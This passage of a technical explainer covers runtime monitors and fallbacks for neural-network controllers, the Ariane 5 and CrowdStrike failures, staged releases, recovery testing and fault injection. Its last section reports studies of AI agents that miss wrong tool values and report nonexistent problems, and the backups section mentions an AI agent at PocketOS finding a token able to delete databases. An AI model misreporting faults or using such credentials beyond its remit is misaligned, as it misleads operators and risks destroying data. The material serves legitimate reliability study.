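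A poor planner still makes the system work less well, because it proposes few permitted actions and leaves the fallback in control much of the time. The result covers only a single monitor between the planner and the equipment. A robot with separate monitors for its arm and its wheels would need a further argument, since two movements that are each safe alone may topple it when combined.

### Sensors that cannot tell two states apart

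The monitor also cannot be both safe and useful if two states produce the same sensor readings but require different decisions. Suppose that keeping to 20 m/s is safe on a dry road and unsafe on ice. Let α be the chance that the monitor permits something unsafe on ice, and β the chance that it prevents the car from keeping its speed on a dry road. Let δ measure how different the sensor readings are in the two cases, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. Wan and colleagues prove that α + β + δ is at least 1.

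If the readings are identical on ice and on dry roads, and the operator tolerates a 1 per cent risk on ice, the monitor must slow the car at least 99 per cent of the time on dry roads too. If δ is 0.3, the minimum falls to 69 per cent. These minimums apply to any monitor that uses the same readings.

A car with such sensors can still drive safely. Its operator can keep it in places where ice never forms. Otherwise, the monitor can permit only speeds that are safe on both surfaces, or hand control to the fallback when no such speed exists. Each choice makes the car less useful, and a vendor who claims otherwise should be able to say which sensor distinguishes the two surfaces.

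### Whether the monitor and the controller fail together

A monitor is most valuable if it works when the main controller fails. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million random inputs.

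Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, sometimes as many as eight. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 130 joint failures. The difference was far too large to be due to chance.

This weakens the case for spending money on several full programs instead of one simple fallback. Foo's slides reproduce Sha's model of the choice, in which a program's reliability is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort put into it. With C at 1 and E at 10, a single program works 90 per cent of the time. If the same effort is split equally among three programs, each works 74 per cent of the time, and a majority is right 83 per cent of the time, even if their faults are independent. By the same formula, three programs do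 better once a single one would be more than about 96 per cent reliable. For software that reliable, the argument for three programs depends on their faults being independent, which Knight and Leveson did not find.

Their experiment compared students' solutions to one exercise, so it does not directly apply to a monitor and a controller, which do different jobs. A neural network and a monitor that calculates stopping distances are less likely to share a programming error than two of those solutions are. But the monitor and the controller may use the same camera, map or assumption about the brakes, and an error in any of these affects both. If the camera fails to show a lorry, the controller will not slow down and the monitor will calculate a large margin.

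Auto GCAS does well by this standard, because a pilot's loss of consciousness has nothing to do with the terrain map or the autopilot. There is much less reason to think that an AI driver and a monitor fail independently when they share a camera, so their developers would have to measure how often both fail on the same scenes.

### Detecting a fault in time

A monitor also protects only the properties it checks. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave simulated cars faulty high-level commands, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. The cars could obey these commands without hitting anything. An ordinary Simplex monitor, which checked only for driving hazards, detected none of the mission faults in 108 runs. The cars completed 44 per cent of their missions, the same as with no monitor.

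Tsai and Hariri then tried a monitor that checked the mission rules against only the car's current state. It detected mission faults in 41 per cent of cases but usually acted too late, so mission success stayed at 44 per cent. A third monitor predicted several steps ahead and rejected commands that would make the mission impossible, which raised success to 73 per cent. It also rejected some acceptable commands, about 8 per cent of them when it predicted four steps ahead.

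In a smaller test, Tsai and Hariri replaced the rule-based planner with a neural network trained for other driving tasks. The network completed 28 per cent of missions alone and 75 per cent with the predictive monitor, the same rate as the rule-based planner with that monitor. This fits the claim that the main controller is replaceable, but each method had only 36 simulated runs, and a 75 per cent success rate is far from a guarantee.

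The fallback slowed the car and kept it in its lane. It took over in all 30 failed runs of the main test but could not prevent the mission from failing. In 24 of them, the car also broke a basic driving-safety limit. Better detection would not have helped much in those runs. The fallback needed more ways to recover, such as planning a new route, but each addition would make it more complex and harder to check.

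### More than one fallback

Several simple fallbacks can cover more situations than one. Jäger and colleagues built a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path and gave it two fallback controllers. The slower one could recover from a wider range of positions, and the faster one returned to the path sooner. Before each step, the monitor checked whether at least one could still recover.

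In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety calculation, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. The robot stayed within 0.98 metres in all 4,000 runs, although the main controller steered the wrong way for three seconds in each. The real robot strayed by as much as 11 metres with the same setting, because its wheels slipped and its motors did not respond instantly.

Jäger and colleagues then made the monitor look further ahead. The largest deviations on the real robot, across three circular tracks, were:

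| Look-ahead | Slower fallback alone | Faster fallback alone | Both fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

At 0.5 seconds, the robot stayed within its limit in all 86 interventions that used a single fallback, but exceeded it in three of the 43 that used the combination. Those are small numbers, but Jäger and colleagues traced the violations to moments when the monitor switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. This switch was safe according to the equations, but the real robot needed more room.

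For a final test on an urban track, Jäger and colleagues used a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds and a neural network as the main controller. Over three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, and the fallback took over from the network only once per run on average, for about a second. The proof covers only the equations. The look-ahead was chosen by experiment, so it has been tested only for this robot on these surfaces. An operator who changed the tyres or sent the robot out in the rain would have to repeat the experiments to find the right look-ahead.

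## Staged release, rollback and recovery

When a fault gets past every limit, the damage depends on how many machines it reaches and how long the operator takes to restore them. Operators can reach fewer machines with a faulty change by releasing it to a few at a time, and can shorten the restoration by practising it. Designers also have to decide what a machine should do immediately after a failure.

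### Fail-safe and fail-operational systems

A fail-safe system enters a harmless state when it fails, usually by stopping. A radiation machine can switch off its beam, for example, and a railway signal can turn red. A fail-operational system, such as an aircraft's flight controls, has no harmless state to enter, so it must keep working through the failure, perhaps less well than before.

Some equipment can stop safely at one stage of use but not at another. A rocket can shut down safely on the launch pad, but a few seconds later it is in flight and cannot do without guidance. Its guidance system therefore needs a backup that can survive whatever disables the primary.

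### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a standby. Both had the same hardware and the same software, which engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a calculation that aligned the inertial reference units before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let controllers resume an interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. Ariane 5 had no use for the feature. The software converted one result, which depended on horizontal speed, from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer with a maximum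 of 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the result became too large to convert.

1. At 36.7 seconds, the conversion failed in the standby unit, which shut down its processor.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same.
3. The main computer had no working unit to switch to, and read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data.
4. It swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
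5. At about 39 seconds, the rocket began to break up under the force of the air, which triggered its self-destruct system.

Both units followed their specification, which required the processor to stop after any exception, an error that interrupts a program's normal running. The designers were thinking of random hardware faults, where a healthy standby can replace a broken unit. But a software error affects both units, and neither could restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's orientation was too difficult.

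Engineers had found seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, believing that those values were physically bounded or had a large safety margin. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The alignment calculation that destroyed the rocket was due to stop about ten seconds later.

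The Board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best estimate. This would probably have saved flight 501, since both units were otherwise working. But the miscalibrated sensor on the Lion Air aircraft also kept sending data, and MCAS acted on it. A unit that continues after an error should mark its data as doubtful, and the receiving computer needs a rule for using that data. Where possible, it is safer to confine an exception to the task that caused it, as the Board also suggested. On flight 501, this would have stopped the unneeded alignment task and left the guidance running.

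### The arithmetic of a trial group

A vendor whose software runs on thousands of machines can use a staged release, sending an update to a small group first and to larger groups only if the first machines stay healthy. Engineers often call the groups rings and the first one a canary. Only the canary is at risk at first, whereas a rocket's first flight puts the whole vehicle at risk. If a problem appears, the vendor can attempt a rollback, which returns the machines to the previous version.

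Suppose an update breaks a fraction f of all machines, and the vendor chooses n trial machines at random. The probability that none of them breaks is (1 − f)^n, so the trial reveals the fault with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. With a fault that breaks 1 per cent of machines, about 300 trial machines give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it:

| Share of machines the update breaks | Trial machines needed for 95% | Machines broken if a million receive it at once |
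|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 500,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

For small f, a trial needs about 3/f machines, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound for failure-free hours. A trial of that size breaks about three machines on average.

These figures assume that staff can tell a new fault from ordinary trouble. If 1 per cent of machines crash on a normal day, a one-day trial on 300 machines will produce about three crashes without the fault and six with it. Six or more crashes would occur by chance on about 8 per cent of normal days, so staff could easily dismiss them. With 3,000 machines, they would expect about 30 crashes without the fault and 60 with it, and chance would almost never explain the difference. Staff also need to look for machines that have stopped reporting, because a crashed machine may be unable to report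 anything.

A larger trial does not help if the trial machines differ from the rest, or if the fault takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. A vendor that tests only on its own new laptops will never see a fault that occurs only with a ten-year-old printer driver. A program that uses up another 1 per cent of a computer's memory each day will pass a one-day trial on any number of machines and fail after about three months.

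Rollback has limits too. If the new version has converted a database to a new format, the old version may not be able to read it, and rollback cannot reverse payments already made. Knight Capital increased its losses when it rolled back seven servers. A vendor should therefore test the rollback as well as the update.

### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, an endpoint detection product. On Windows, Falcon's sensor includes a driver that runs in the operating system's kernel.

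CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated its sensor. New versions of the sensor software went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files of detection rules, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data rather than code, had no staged release because the company wanted them to reach customers quickly. Customers who kept an older version of the sensor still received the newest rules.

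In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of rule for attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism through which programs exchange data. A definition file listed 21 input fields for these rules, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), several checks missed the difference:

- All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.
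- The rules released in March and April also used a wildcard there, and worked normally on customers' computers.
- The Content Validator, the program that checks new rules before release, relied on the definition file and assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.

By July the first of these rules had been in use for more than four months, but no rule had required the sensor to read the 21st field, so that record was no evidence about it. Similarly, Ariane 4's successful flights were poor evidence of how its software would behave at a speed Ariane 4 never reached.

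At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required the sensor to actually check the 21st value. When Windows next notified the sensor of relevant activity, the sensor looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20. It treated whatever was in the adjoining memory as an address and tried to read from it, but the address was invalid. In an ordinary application, this error would normally have crashed only that application, but the sensor was running in the kernel, so Windows crashed.

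CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rules at 05:27, after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received them but could not repair those that had crashed. The file containing the rules was already on their disks and the driver loaded early in start-up, so a computer could crash again before it downloaded the correction. To repair a computer, staff had to start Windows in safe mode and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. They had to do this by hand on each computer unless their administrators could automate it, as TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported.

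Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the 8.5 million affected machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. If each repair took ten minutes, repairing them all would take about 1.4 million hours. Ten days after the release, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were online again.

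A very small trial would probably have prevented most of this. Even if the rules had crashed only half the computers that loaded them, a trial on five machines would have had a 97 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1 per cent of its customers' machines and taken the same 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

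There was little reason to hurry that day, because the new rules were meant to collect data on possible attack techniques, and an hour's delay would have done customers little harm. Speed matters more when a vendor needs to block an attack already in progress. Even then, releasing the rules to a few hundred machines a few minutes before the rest would catch a fault as severe as this one.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

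By 6 August, when it published its analysis, CrowdStrike had made or scheduled these changes:

| Weakness | Change | Timing in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The definition and the code disagreed on the number of fields | The software that builds the sensor compares the two | In use from 27 July |
| The sensor could read past the end of the list | The sensor checks the length of the list first | Added 25 July, general release due by 9 August |
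| The validator assumed 21 values | The validator rejects rules that need more values than the sensor supplies | Due by 19 August |
| Tests used a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests put a specific value in each field | In place by 6 August |
| Rules had no staged release | Rules go out in rings with monitoring, and customers can choose when and where to install them | In place by 6 August |

The length check and the staged release are the most valuable of these. The check prevents this kind of crash even if the validator fails again, and staging can limit the damage from a fault nobody anticipated. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

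Microsoft now requires security vendors in its partner programme to test their incident response, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Microsoft, 2025). They must also release updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the results, according to *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (SecurityWeek, 2025). Microsoft has also added Quick Machine Recovery, which can remotely repair computers that cannot start. This addresses the costliest part of the July failure, when technicians had to visit machines one by one.

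Moving security software out of the kernel has taken longer. Microsoft planned to give selected vendors a private preview of an alternative in July 2025, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. The finished version, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. It lets a security product run as an ordinary program while Windows reports activity to it, such as file changes or new processes.

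An ordinary program can protect a computer only if Windows lets it block events as well as detect them. Pavel Yosifovich found that the preview reported when a process was starting but appeared to give the security product no way to block it, according to Elastic's *Endpoint Protection & Security*. Microsoft's *What's next* says that products using the released version can block events.

In late 2026, security products had barely begun to move out of the kernel. Microsoft's announcement lists eight products that will use the platform, but only two, Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint, had dates in 2026. CrowdStrike planned to adopt it in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft expected to have only a preview of its own Defender ready. CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, Alex Ionescu, described the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection"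 that Falcon already provides. So Falcon will apparently keep a kernel driver, and an error in that driver could still crash Windows.

### Recovery objectives and backups

An operator needs to back up its data and set recovery targets before any loss occurs. The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable interruption to a service. The recovery point objective is the greatest acceptable loss of recent data, measured as a period of time. For example, a booking company might accept four hours without its system and the loss of one hour of bookings.

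Hourly backups would not quite meet the second objective. Suppose each backup records the data as it stands on the hour but takes ten minutes to finish. If the system fails at 14:09, the 14:00 backup is incomplete and the company has to use the one from 13:00, losing 69 minutes of bookings. The worst-case loss is the interval between backups plus the time a backup takes to finish.

Only a timed restoration can show that a company can turn a backup into a working service soon enough. A report that the backup succeeded shows only that a program copied some data. The copy may lack an essential table, or the company may have lost the key that decrypts it. Even a perfect copy may take two days to load.

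Some companies keep a second live copy of their database, which helps if a disk fails. But the copy repeats every change to the original, including a mistaken deletion, so they also need older copies that ordinary operations cannot alter.

Those copies need different credentials from the system they protect. If a token like the one the AI agent found at PocketOS can delete the backups as well as the production database, a single error or theft can destroy both. The production system should be able to add new backups but not change or remove old ones. A separate account, whose credentials the production system cannot reach, can control deletion. Some storage services can also lock a backup so that nobody can delete it before a set date.

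Staff also have to be able to reach the backups when everything else is down. If a company stores the decryption key only on the server it is trying to restore, it can't decrypt the backup.

### A recovery test

The invented booking company has 6 terabytes of data and the two objectives above, four hours and one hour. It might test its recovery as follows.

1. Managers choose a failure to simulate, the loss of the whole database at 14:25, and do not tell the staff on duty when it will happen.
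2. Engineers prepare an environment with no connection to the live system, so that a mistake cannot overwrite real bookings or send emails to customers.
3. The clock starts at 14:25. Staff investigate the alarm and decide at 14:45 to restore from backup.
4. Someone who did not write the recovery instructions follows them. Finding the decryption key takes until 15:30, and setting up the servers takes until 15:40.
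5. The data loads at 500 megabytes per second, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, until 19:00.
6. Staff compare the number of bookings and the account totals with figures saved before the failure. They then make and cancel a test booking, finishing at 19:40.
7. The team records every delay, corrects the causes and schedules another test.

The recovery took 5 hours and 15 minutes, so the company missed its first objective, recovery within 4 hours, even though the backup was sound. Everything except loading the data took 1 hour and 55 minutes. That leaves 2 hours and 5 minutes for loading, which would require a rate of 800 megabytes per second. Keeping the key somewhere easier to find would also help.

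The company met its second objective because the 14:00 backup was complete, so it lost only 25 minutes of bookings. This was partly luck, since it would have lost 69 minutes of bookings if the failure had happened 16 minutes earlier. One test measures the loss from a failure at one moment, so the company has to calculate the worst case separately.

A system restored into a separate environment may work for a few testers but fail when thousands of customers return at once. Switching real customers to the recovered system is a better test, but it can cause the outage the company is trying to avoid. Many operators would do well to start with isolated tests and move real traffic only after several have succeeded.

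### What financial firms must do

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies since 17 January 2025. Article 12 requires them to set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function, taking account of how critical it is, and to test backup and restoration procedures periodically. When a firm restores data on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source. Article 11 requires all but the smallest firms to test continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, with scenarios that include cyberattacks and a switch to backup facilities.

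In the United States, the SEC adopted Regulation SCI in 2014 for stock exchanges, clearing agencies, large alternative trading venues and some other market institutions. It does not cover a broker such as Knight Capital unless the broker runs a large enough trading venue. The regulation requires backup facilities in different geographical areas and plans reasonably designed to resume critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption and trading by the next business day. Each institution must test its plans with selected members or participants at least once a year, because an exchange that has recovered still needs participants who can trade on it.

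The US rule is more specific about time, but its two-hour figure is a planning target, so an institution that takes three hours has not automatically broken the rule. DORA lets most firms choose their own recovery objectives. This suits a law that covers both small insurers and major banks, but it also allows a firm to choose lenient ones. Neither requires firms to publish the results of their recovery tests, so a customer who wants to know how long a restoration took has to ask, preferably before signing the contract.

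## Fault injection: causing failures on purpose to test the limits

Fault injection means causing faults deliberately to see whether a system detects, contains and survives them. For example, an engineer may switch off one of a train's three safety computers and check that the other two still apply the brakes when they should. Many protective mechanisms run only when something goes wrong, perhaps once in several years, so engineers learn little about how well they work by waiting for real faults. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many communication faults are too timing-dependent or too unsafe for researchers to wait for in a live system.

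Fault injection examines how a running system handles faults when the tester deliberately breaks part of it or its surroundings. The inputs can stay ordinary, whereas ordinary testing varies the inputs to an intact system. A security tester looks for a route that an attacker could use, so a single success matters however unlikely it would be by accident. Mutation testing also puts errors into programs, but it does so to find out whether a program's tests detect them, as *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) explains.

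### The parts of an experiment

Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, proposed testing fault tolerance by injecting physical faults into a prototype. Their scheme, which Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) restate in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, has four parts:

- the faults to inject;
- the activation, which is the workload that runs meanwhile and without which a fault may have no effect;
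- the readouts, or what the testers record in each run;
- the measures they calculate from many runs, such as the share of faults handled or the average time to detection.

The 1993 paper applies the scheme to Delta-4, a European computer network designed to keep working when one of its machines fails. Each machine had a network controller that was supposed to disconnect it if a fault occurred. Arlat and colleagues forced false signals onto the pins of 86 chips in one controller while four machines exchanged messages. They recorded whether the faulty machine disconnected itself and whether the other three carried on correctly. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or roughly 70 days of running time.

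In one typical set of injected faults, 93 per cent produced an error. The rest tested nothing, because the system never used the faulty signal. Some errors seemed to disappear without the controller detecting them. Another mechanism might have removed them, or they might still have been present when observation ended, so a cautious tester would not count them as successes.

### An experiment on a braking monitor

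The car in the earlier braking example travels at 20 metres per second and needs 43.3 metres to stop. Its monitor hands control to the fallback when the radar shows a gap of 46.5 metres, and the fallback keeps control until the car stops. Suppose the car also has a camera that measures the gap. If the two readings differ by more than 5 metres at three checks in a row, the monitor treats this as a fault and brakes. Detecting a fault this way can take 0.3 seconds, during which the car travels 6 metres.

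1. Engineers drive the car towards a soft dummy at a steady speed and record a run with no fault.
2. They repeat the run and, at a chosen gap, start adding 20 metres to every radar reading.
3. They record when the fault began, when the monitor reacted and where the car stopped.
4. They start the fault at other gaps and compare the results.

| True gap when the fault begins | True gap when the monitor reacts | Result |
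|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 54 m | Stops with 10.7 m to spare |
| 50 m | 44 m | Stops with 0.7 m to spare |
| 48 m | 42 m | Hits the dummy at 4 m/s |
| 45 m | 46.5 m, before the fault | Stops with 3.2 m to spare |

At 48 metres, the monitor detects the fault too late. If the engineers recorded only whether it detected the fault, they would count this run as a success.

Only faults that begin between 46.5 and 49.3 metres cause a collision, and the car covers that distance in 0.14 seconds. If engineers started the fault at a random point in the last 100 metres, about 3 per cent of runs would end in a collision, and the engineers would need a little over 100 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. One fix is to use the shorter of the two readings whenever they disagree, although a faulty camera will then sometimes make the car brake unnecessarily.

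### Methods of injection

| Method | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical disturbance | Radiation, electrical interference, false signals on a chip's pins | Tests the real hardware with its software unchanged | Needs special equipment and can be hard to repeat |
| Flipped bits | Changing one bit of a stored program | Cheap and precise | Many flips have no effect |
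| Altered code | Leaving out a function call | Imitates programming mistakes | The mistakes may be unrealistic |
| Delayed, lost or corrupted messages | Holding back a sensor reading | Leaves the programs at both ends unchanged | Does not imitate every fault inside those programs |
| Simulation and replay | Repeating a recorded run with one response changed | Can repeat a failure exactly, with nobody at risk | Covers only what the model or recording includes |

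The injection method affects which defences an experiment tests. *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues, 2003) reports trials of four methods on MARS, a system of linked computers developed in Vienna. A faulty MARS computer was supposed to stop sending messages, or at least send only messages that the others could recognise as wrong. The researchers ran the same program on the computer under test and on a healthy one, and used a third to compare the two.

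Researchers exposed processors to radiation, forced signals onto pins, applied bursts of electromagnetic interference, and flipped bits in the program before loading it. Hardware checks caught most of the errors in nearly all the physical tests. When they flipped bits in the program's data, checks on the program's messages and repeated calculations caught more than 95 per cent of the resulting errors. Those checks caught less than 4 per cent of the errors from any physical method, because the hardware had usually caught them already. An engineer who only flipped bits in data would therefore have learned little about the hardware checks.

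In one configuration of the radiation tests, the computer ran every task twice and compared the results, so a momentary fault should not have caused a wrong message. However, about 0.5 per cent of the errors still led to wrong messages. Arlat and colleagues suspected that radiation had sometimes caused a longer-lasting fault that spoiled both runs in the same way. The wrong messages stopped when they added a third run with a known answer, although they could not fully prove the explanation.

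Electromagnetic interference was the hardest to repeat, since a slight change in voltage could produce quite different results.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 grades requirements from ASIL A, the least demanding, to ASIL D. It recommends fault injection at levels A and B and highly recommends it at C and D, according to *Functional Safety Verification for ISO 26262*, a presentation about chip design. Embitel's *Fault Injection Testing of Safety Critical Automotive Software* quotes the standard's examples for testing individual pieces of software: corrupting variables, altering code and corrupting processor registers. These examples leave developers much choice, so a buyer whose supplier reports fault injection under ISO 26262 should ask for the list of faults and the results.

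### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that a system handles a fault when one occurs. If faults occur at a rate λ and coverage is c, unhandled faults occur at a rate of λ(1 − c). A computer that has a fault every 1,000 hours and handles 99.9 per cent of its faults will have an unhandled fault about every million hours.

Testers first have to decide what counts as handling a fault. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) requires that the system detect the fault, take suitable corrective action and still produce acceptable output. The late detection at 48 metres would fail this test.

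Suppose a monitor handles all of 3,000 injected faults. The testers can then claim with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below about 0.1 per cent, using the 3/n rule for failure-free testing. If real faults occurred once every 1,000 hours, collecting the same evidence from one machine in service would take about 342 years.

The final version of Delta-4 failed to tolerate 18 of the 4,019 injected faults that produced errors. Arlat and colleagues therefore estimated coverage at 99.55 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence limits of 99.34 and 99.70. Two earlier versions had achieved only 85.0 and 90.3 per cent. They attributed most of the final improvement to duplicated, self-checking hardware. The injections also helped the developers debug the communication software, even though the project used formal verification on its protocols.

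Small uncertainties in coverage have large effects on estimates of reliability. Arlat and colleagues estimated that the network would run about 2,000 times as long as a single machine before its first failure, under the more favourable of two assumptions about how failures spread. Because of the uncertainty in coverage alone, the figure could be anywhere from 800 to 4,000.

The 0.1 per cent bound is valid only if all 3,000 faults tested the monitor. In one series on MARS, up to 42 per cent of the flipped bits had no visible effect. At 42 per cent, only 1,740 of the 3,000 injections would count, and the bound would rise to about 0.17 per cent.

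The bound also applies only to faults drawn the same way as those in the experiment. Arlat and colleagues assume in their estimates that testers choose faults and workloads at random, in proportion to how often each occurs in service. Suppose all 3,000 injected faults were flipped bits, but one in five real faults is a delayed message, and the monitor misses 5 per cent of delayed messages. Its overall miss rate is then at least 1 per cent, ten times the claimed bound, and testers would never discover this by flipping more bits. Testers who know the real proportions can measure coverage for each kind of fault and weight the results, but for a new system they often have to guess the proportions.

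### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Software mistakes are particularly difficult to imitate. *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection* (Madeira, Costa and Vieira, 2000) compared real software faults with those that a tool could produce by corrupting a running program. The tool could not imitate about 44 per cent of the real faults. Changing numbers in memory cannot easily reproduce the effect of, for example, twenty missing lines of code.

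Later tools changed the code itself, copying patterns from known defects such as missing function calls and wrong parameters. Some of these injected faults were unrealistic because developers' tests would have caught them before release. *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2010) concluded that 15 per cent of the more than 40,000 faults injected into a database system would not realistically have escaped testing. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2013), a larger study of three systems with more than 3.8 million experiments, found that the share could be as high as 72 per cent. A high coverage figure based on such faults may mainly reflect problems that customers would never encounter.

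One response is to choose more realistic faults. The 2013 study used classification algorithms to remove unrealistic ones. *IBIR* (2020) uses reports of real bugs to decide where to inject faults and which kinds to inject. Roughly, an injected fault is coupled to a real one if tests that detect the injected fault also detect the real one. IBIR's faults were coupled to real ones about 50 times as often as those from ordinary mutation testing.

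Another reply is that a monitor responds to an error, whatever caused it. If a programming mistake and a flipped bit put the same wrong speed in the same place, the monitor must respond in the same way. This is why Arlat and colleagues compared the errors that different fault-injection methods produced. On MARS, flipping bits in a program's instructions imitated hardware faults fairly well, while flipping bits in its data did not.

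Even an unrealistic fault can expose a real flaw. The braking monitor reacts too late at 48 metres, no matter how rarely a radar adds 20 metres to its readings. If engineers treat the main controller as untrusted in the safety argument, they are assuming that it may send commands no ordinary bug is likely to produce, so testers should try those commands too. These replies justify using fault injection to find and repair flaws, but they give much weaker support for a coverage percentage, which still depends on how often each kind of fault occurs in service.

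### Chaos engineering

Chaos engineering means injecting faults into a live service while customers are using it. Netflix made it well known with ChaosMonkey, a program that shuts down its servers at random. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), by engineers at the company, recommends running such experiments automatically and continuously. A typical one has five steps:

1. Engineers choose a measure of normal service that reflects what customers experience. Netflix uses the number of videos started per second.
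2. They state a hypothesis, such as that losing one server will not change this number.
3. They expose only a small share of customers and keep a similar group for comparison.
4. They set a stopping rule, such as ending the experiment if video starts stay below the normal range for 30 seconds.
5. They inject the fault, compare the groups, and repair any weakness before trying a larger fault.

Suppose customers try to start 10,000 videos a second and the fault blocks every start in the exposed group. With 1 per cent of customers exposed, the 30-second rule limits the loss to about 3,000 starts, compared with 300,000 if everyone were exposed.

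The argument for injecting faults into the live service is that a test copy lacks the real traffic and accumulated oddities of the original. Engineers may be more cautious in practice than this argument suggests. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of published guidance and experience, found surprisingly few sources that dealt with experiments on live services.

*Chaos Engineering of Ethereum Blockchain Clients* (2021) describes a fault-injection exercise on Ethereum, a network of independently run computers that keep a shared record of transactions. The researchers recorded the normal behaviour of two widely used Ethereum programs, then made the operating system return errors to one program at a time. Some errors crashed the program immediately, and it recovered fully from others. The exercise carried little risk because the rest of the network does not depend on any one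 computer.

The case against live experiments is strong where people could be hurt. A Netflix customer who loses a few seconds of a film can start it again, but nobody can undo a radiation overdose. A stopping rule helps only if harm builds slowly enough for someone to intervene, and the Therac-25 delivered its overdoses in seconds. Exposing fewer patients does not reduce the harm to each one.

Railway engineers use safer substitutes for live tests. *ETCS On-board Unit Safety Testing* describes how developers corrupted the communications of a train's safety computer during simulated journeys. *Validating a Safety Critical Railway Application Using Fault Injection* describes a tool that imitates hardware faults in a signalling system through a chip's test connection. A simulation may not match the real machine, so some teams move gradually to live tests, as the F-16 team did.

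### False data and broken tools for AI agents

Researchers now use fault injection on AI agents, usually with a program that sits between the agent and its tools and can return an error, change an answer or withhold a reply. Agents behave differently from run to run even without a fault, so these experiments need repeated fault-free runs for comparison.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In each faulty trial, a tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if it had been renamed, or returned a plausible wrong value. Agents treated 91.3 per cent of the explicit errors as problems, but only 58.8 per cent of the wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of comparable cases where nothing was wrong. Instructing one pair of models to check every result made no measurable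 difference.

After a timeout, agents reached the same final state as in a fault-free run 59.6 per cent of the time, close to the 63.3 per cent agreement between two fault-free runs. Of the four faults, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9 per cent.

Models that reason at length before answering detected a share of faults 9.3 percentage points lower than similar models without that step, changed their plans more often, and recovered about equally well.

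Mazumder and Lia's *AgentCheck* (2026) is a testing tool that records an agent's real tool responses and replays them with only one changed, so a developer can try a repair against the same failure. Five agent configurations each passed between 77 and 105 of 120 scenarios, and all did worst on stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised success on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but success with stale data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10, possibly because a retry fetches the same stale data.

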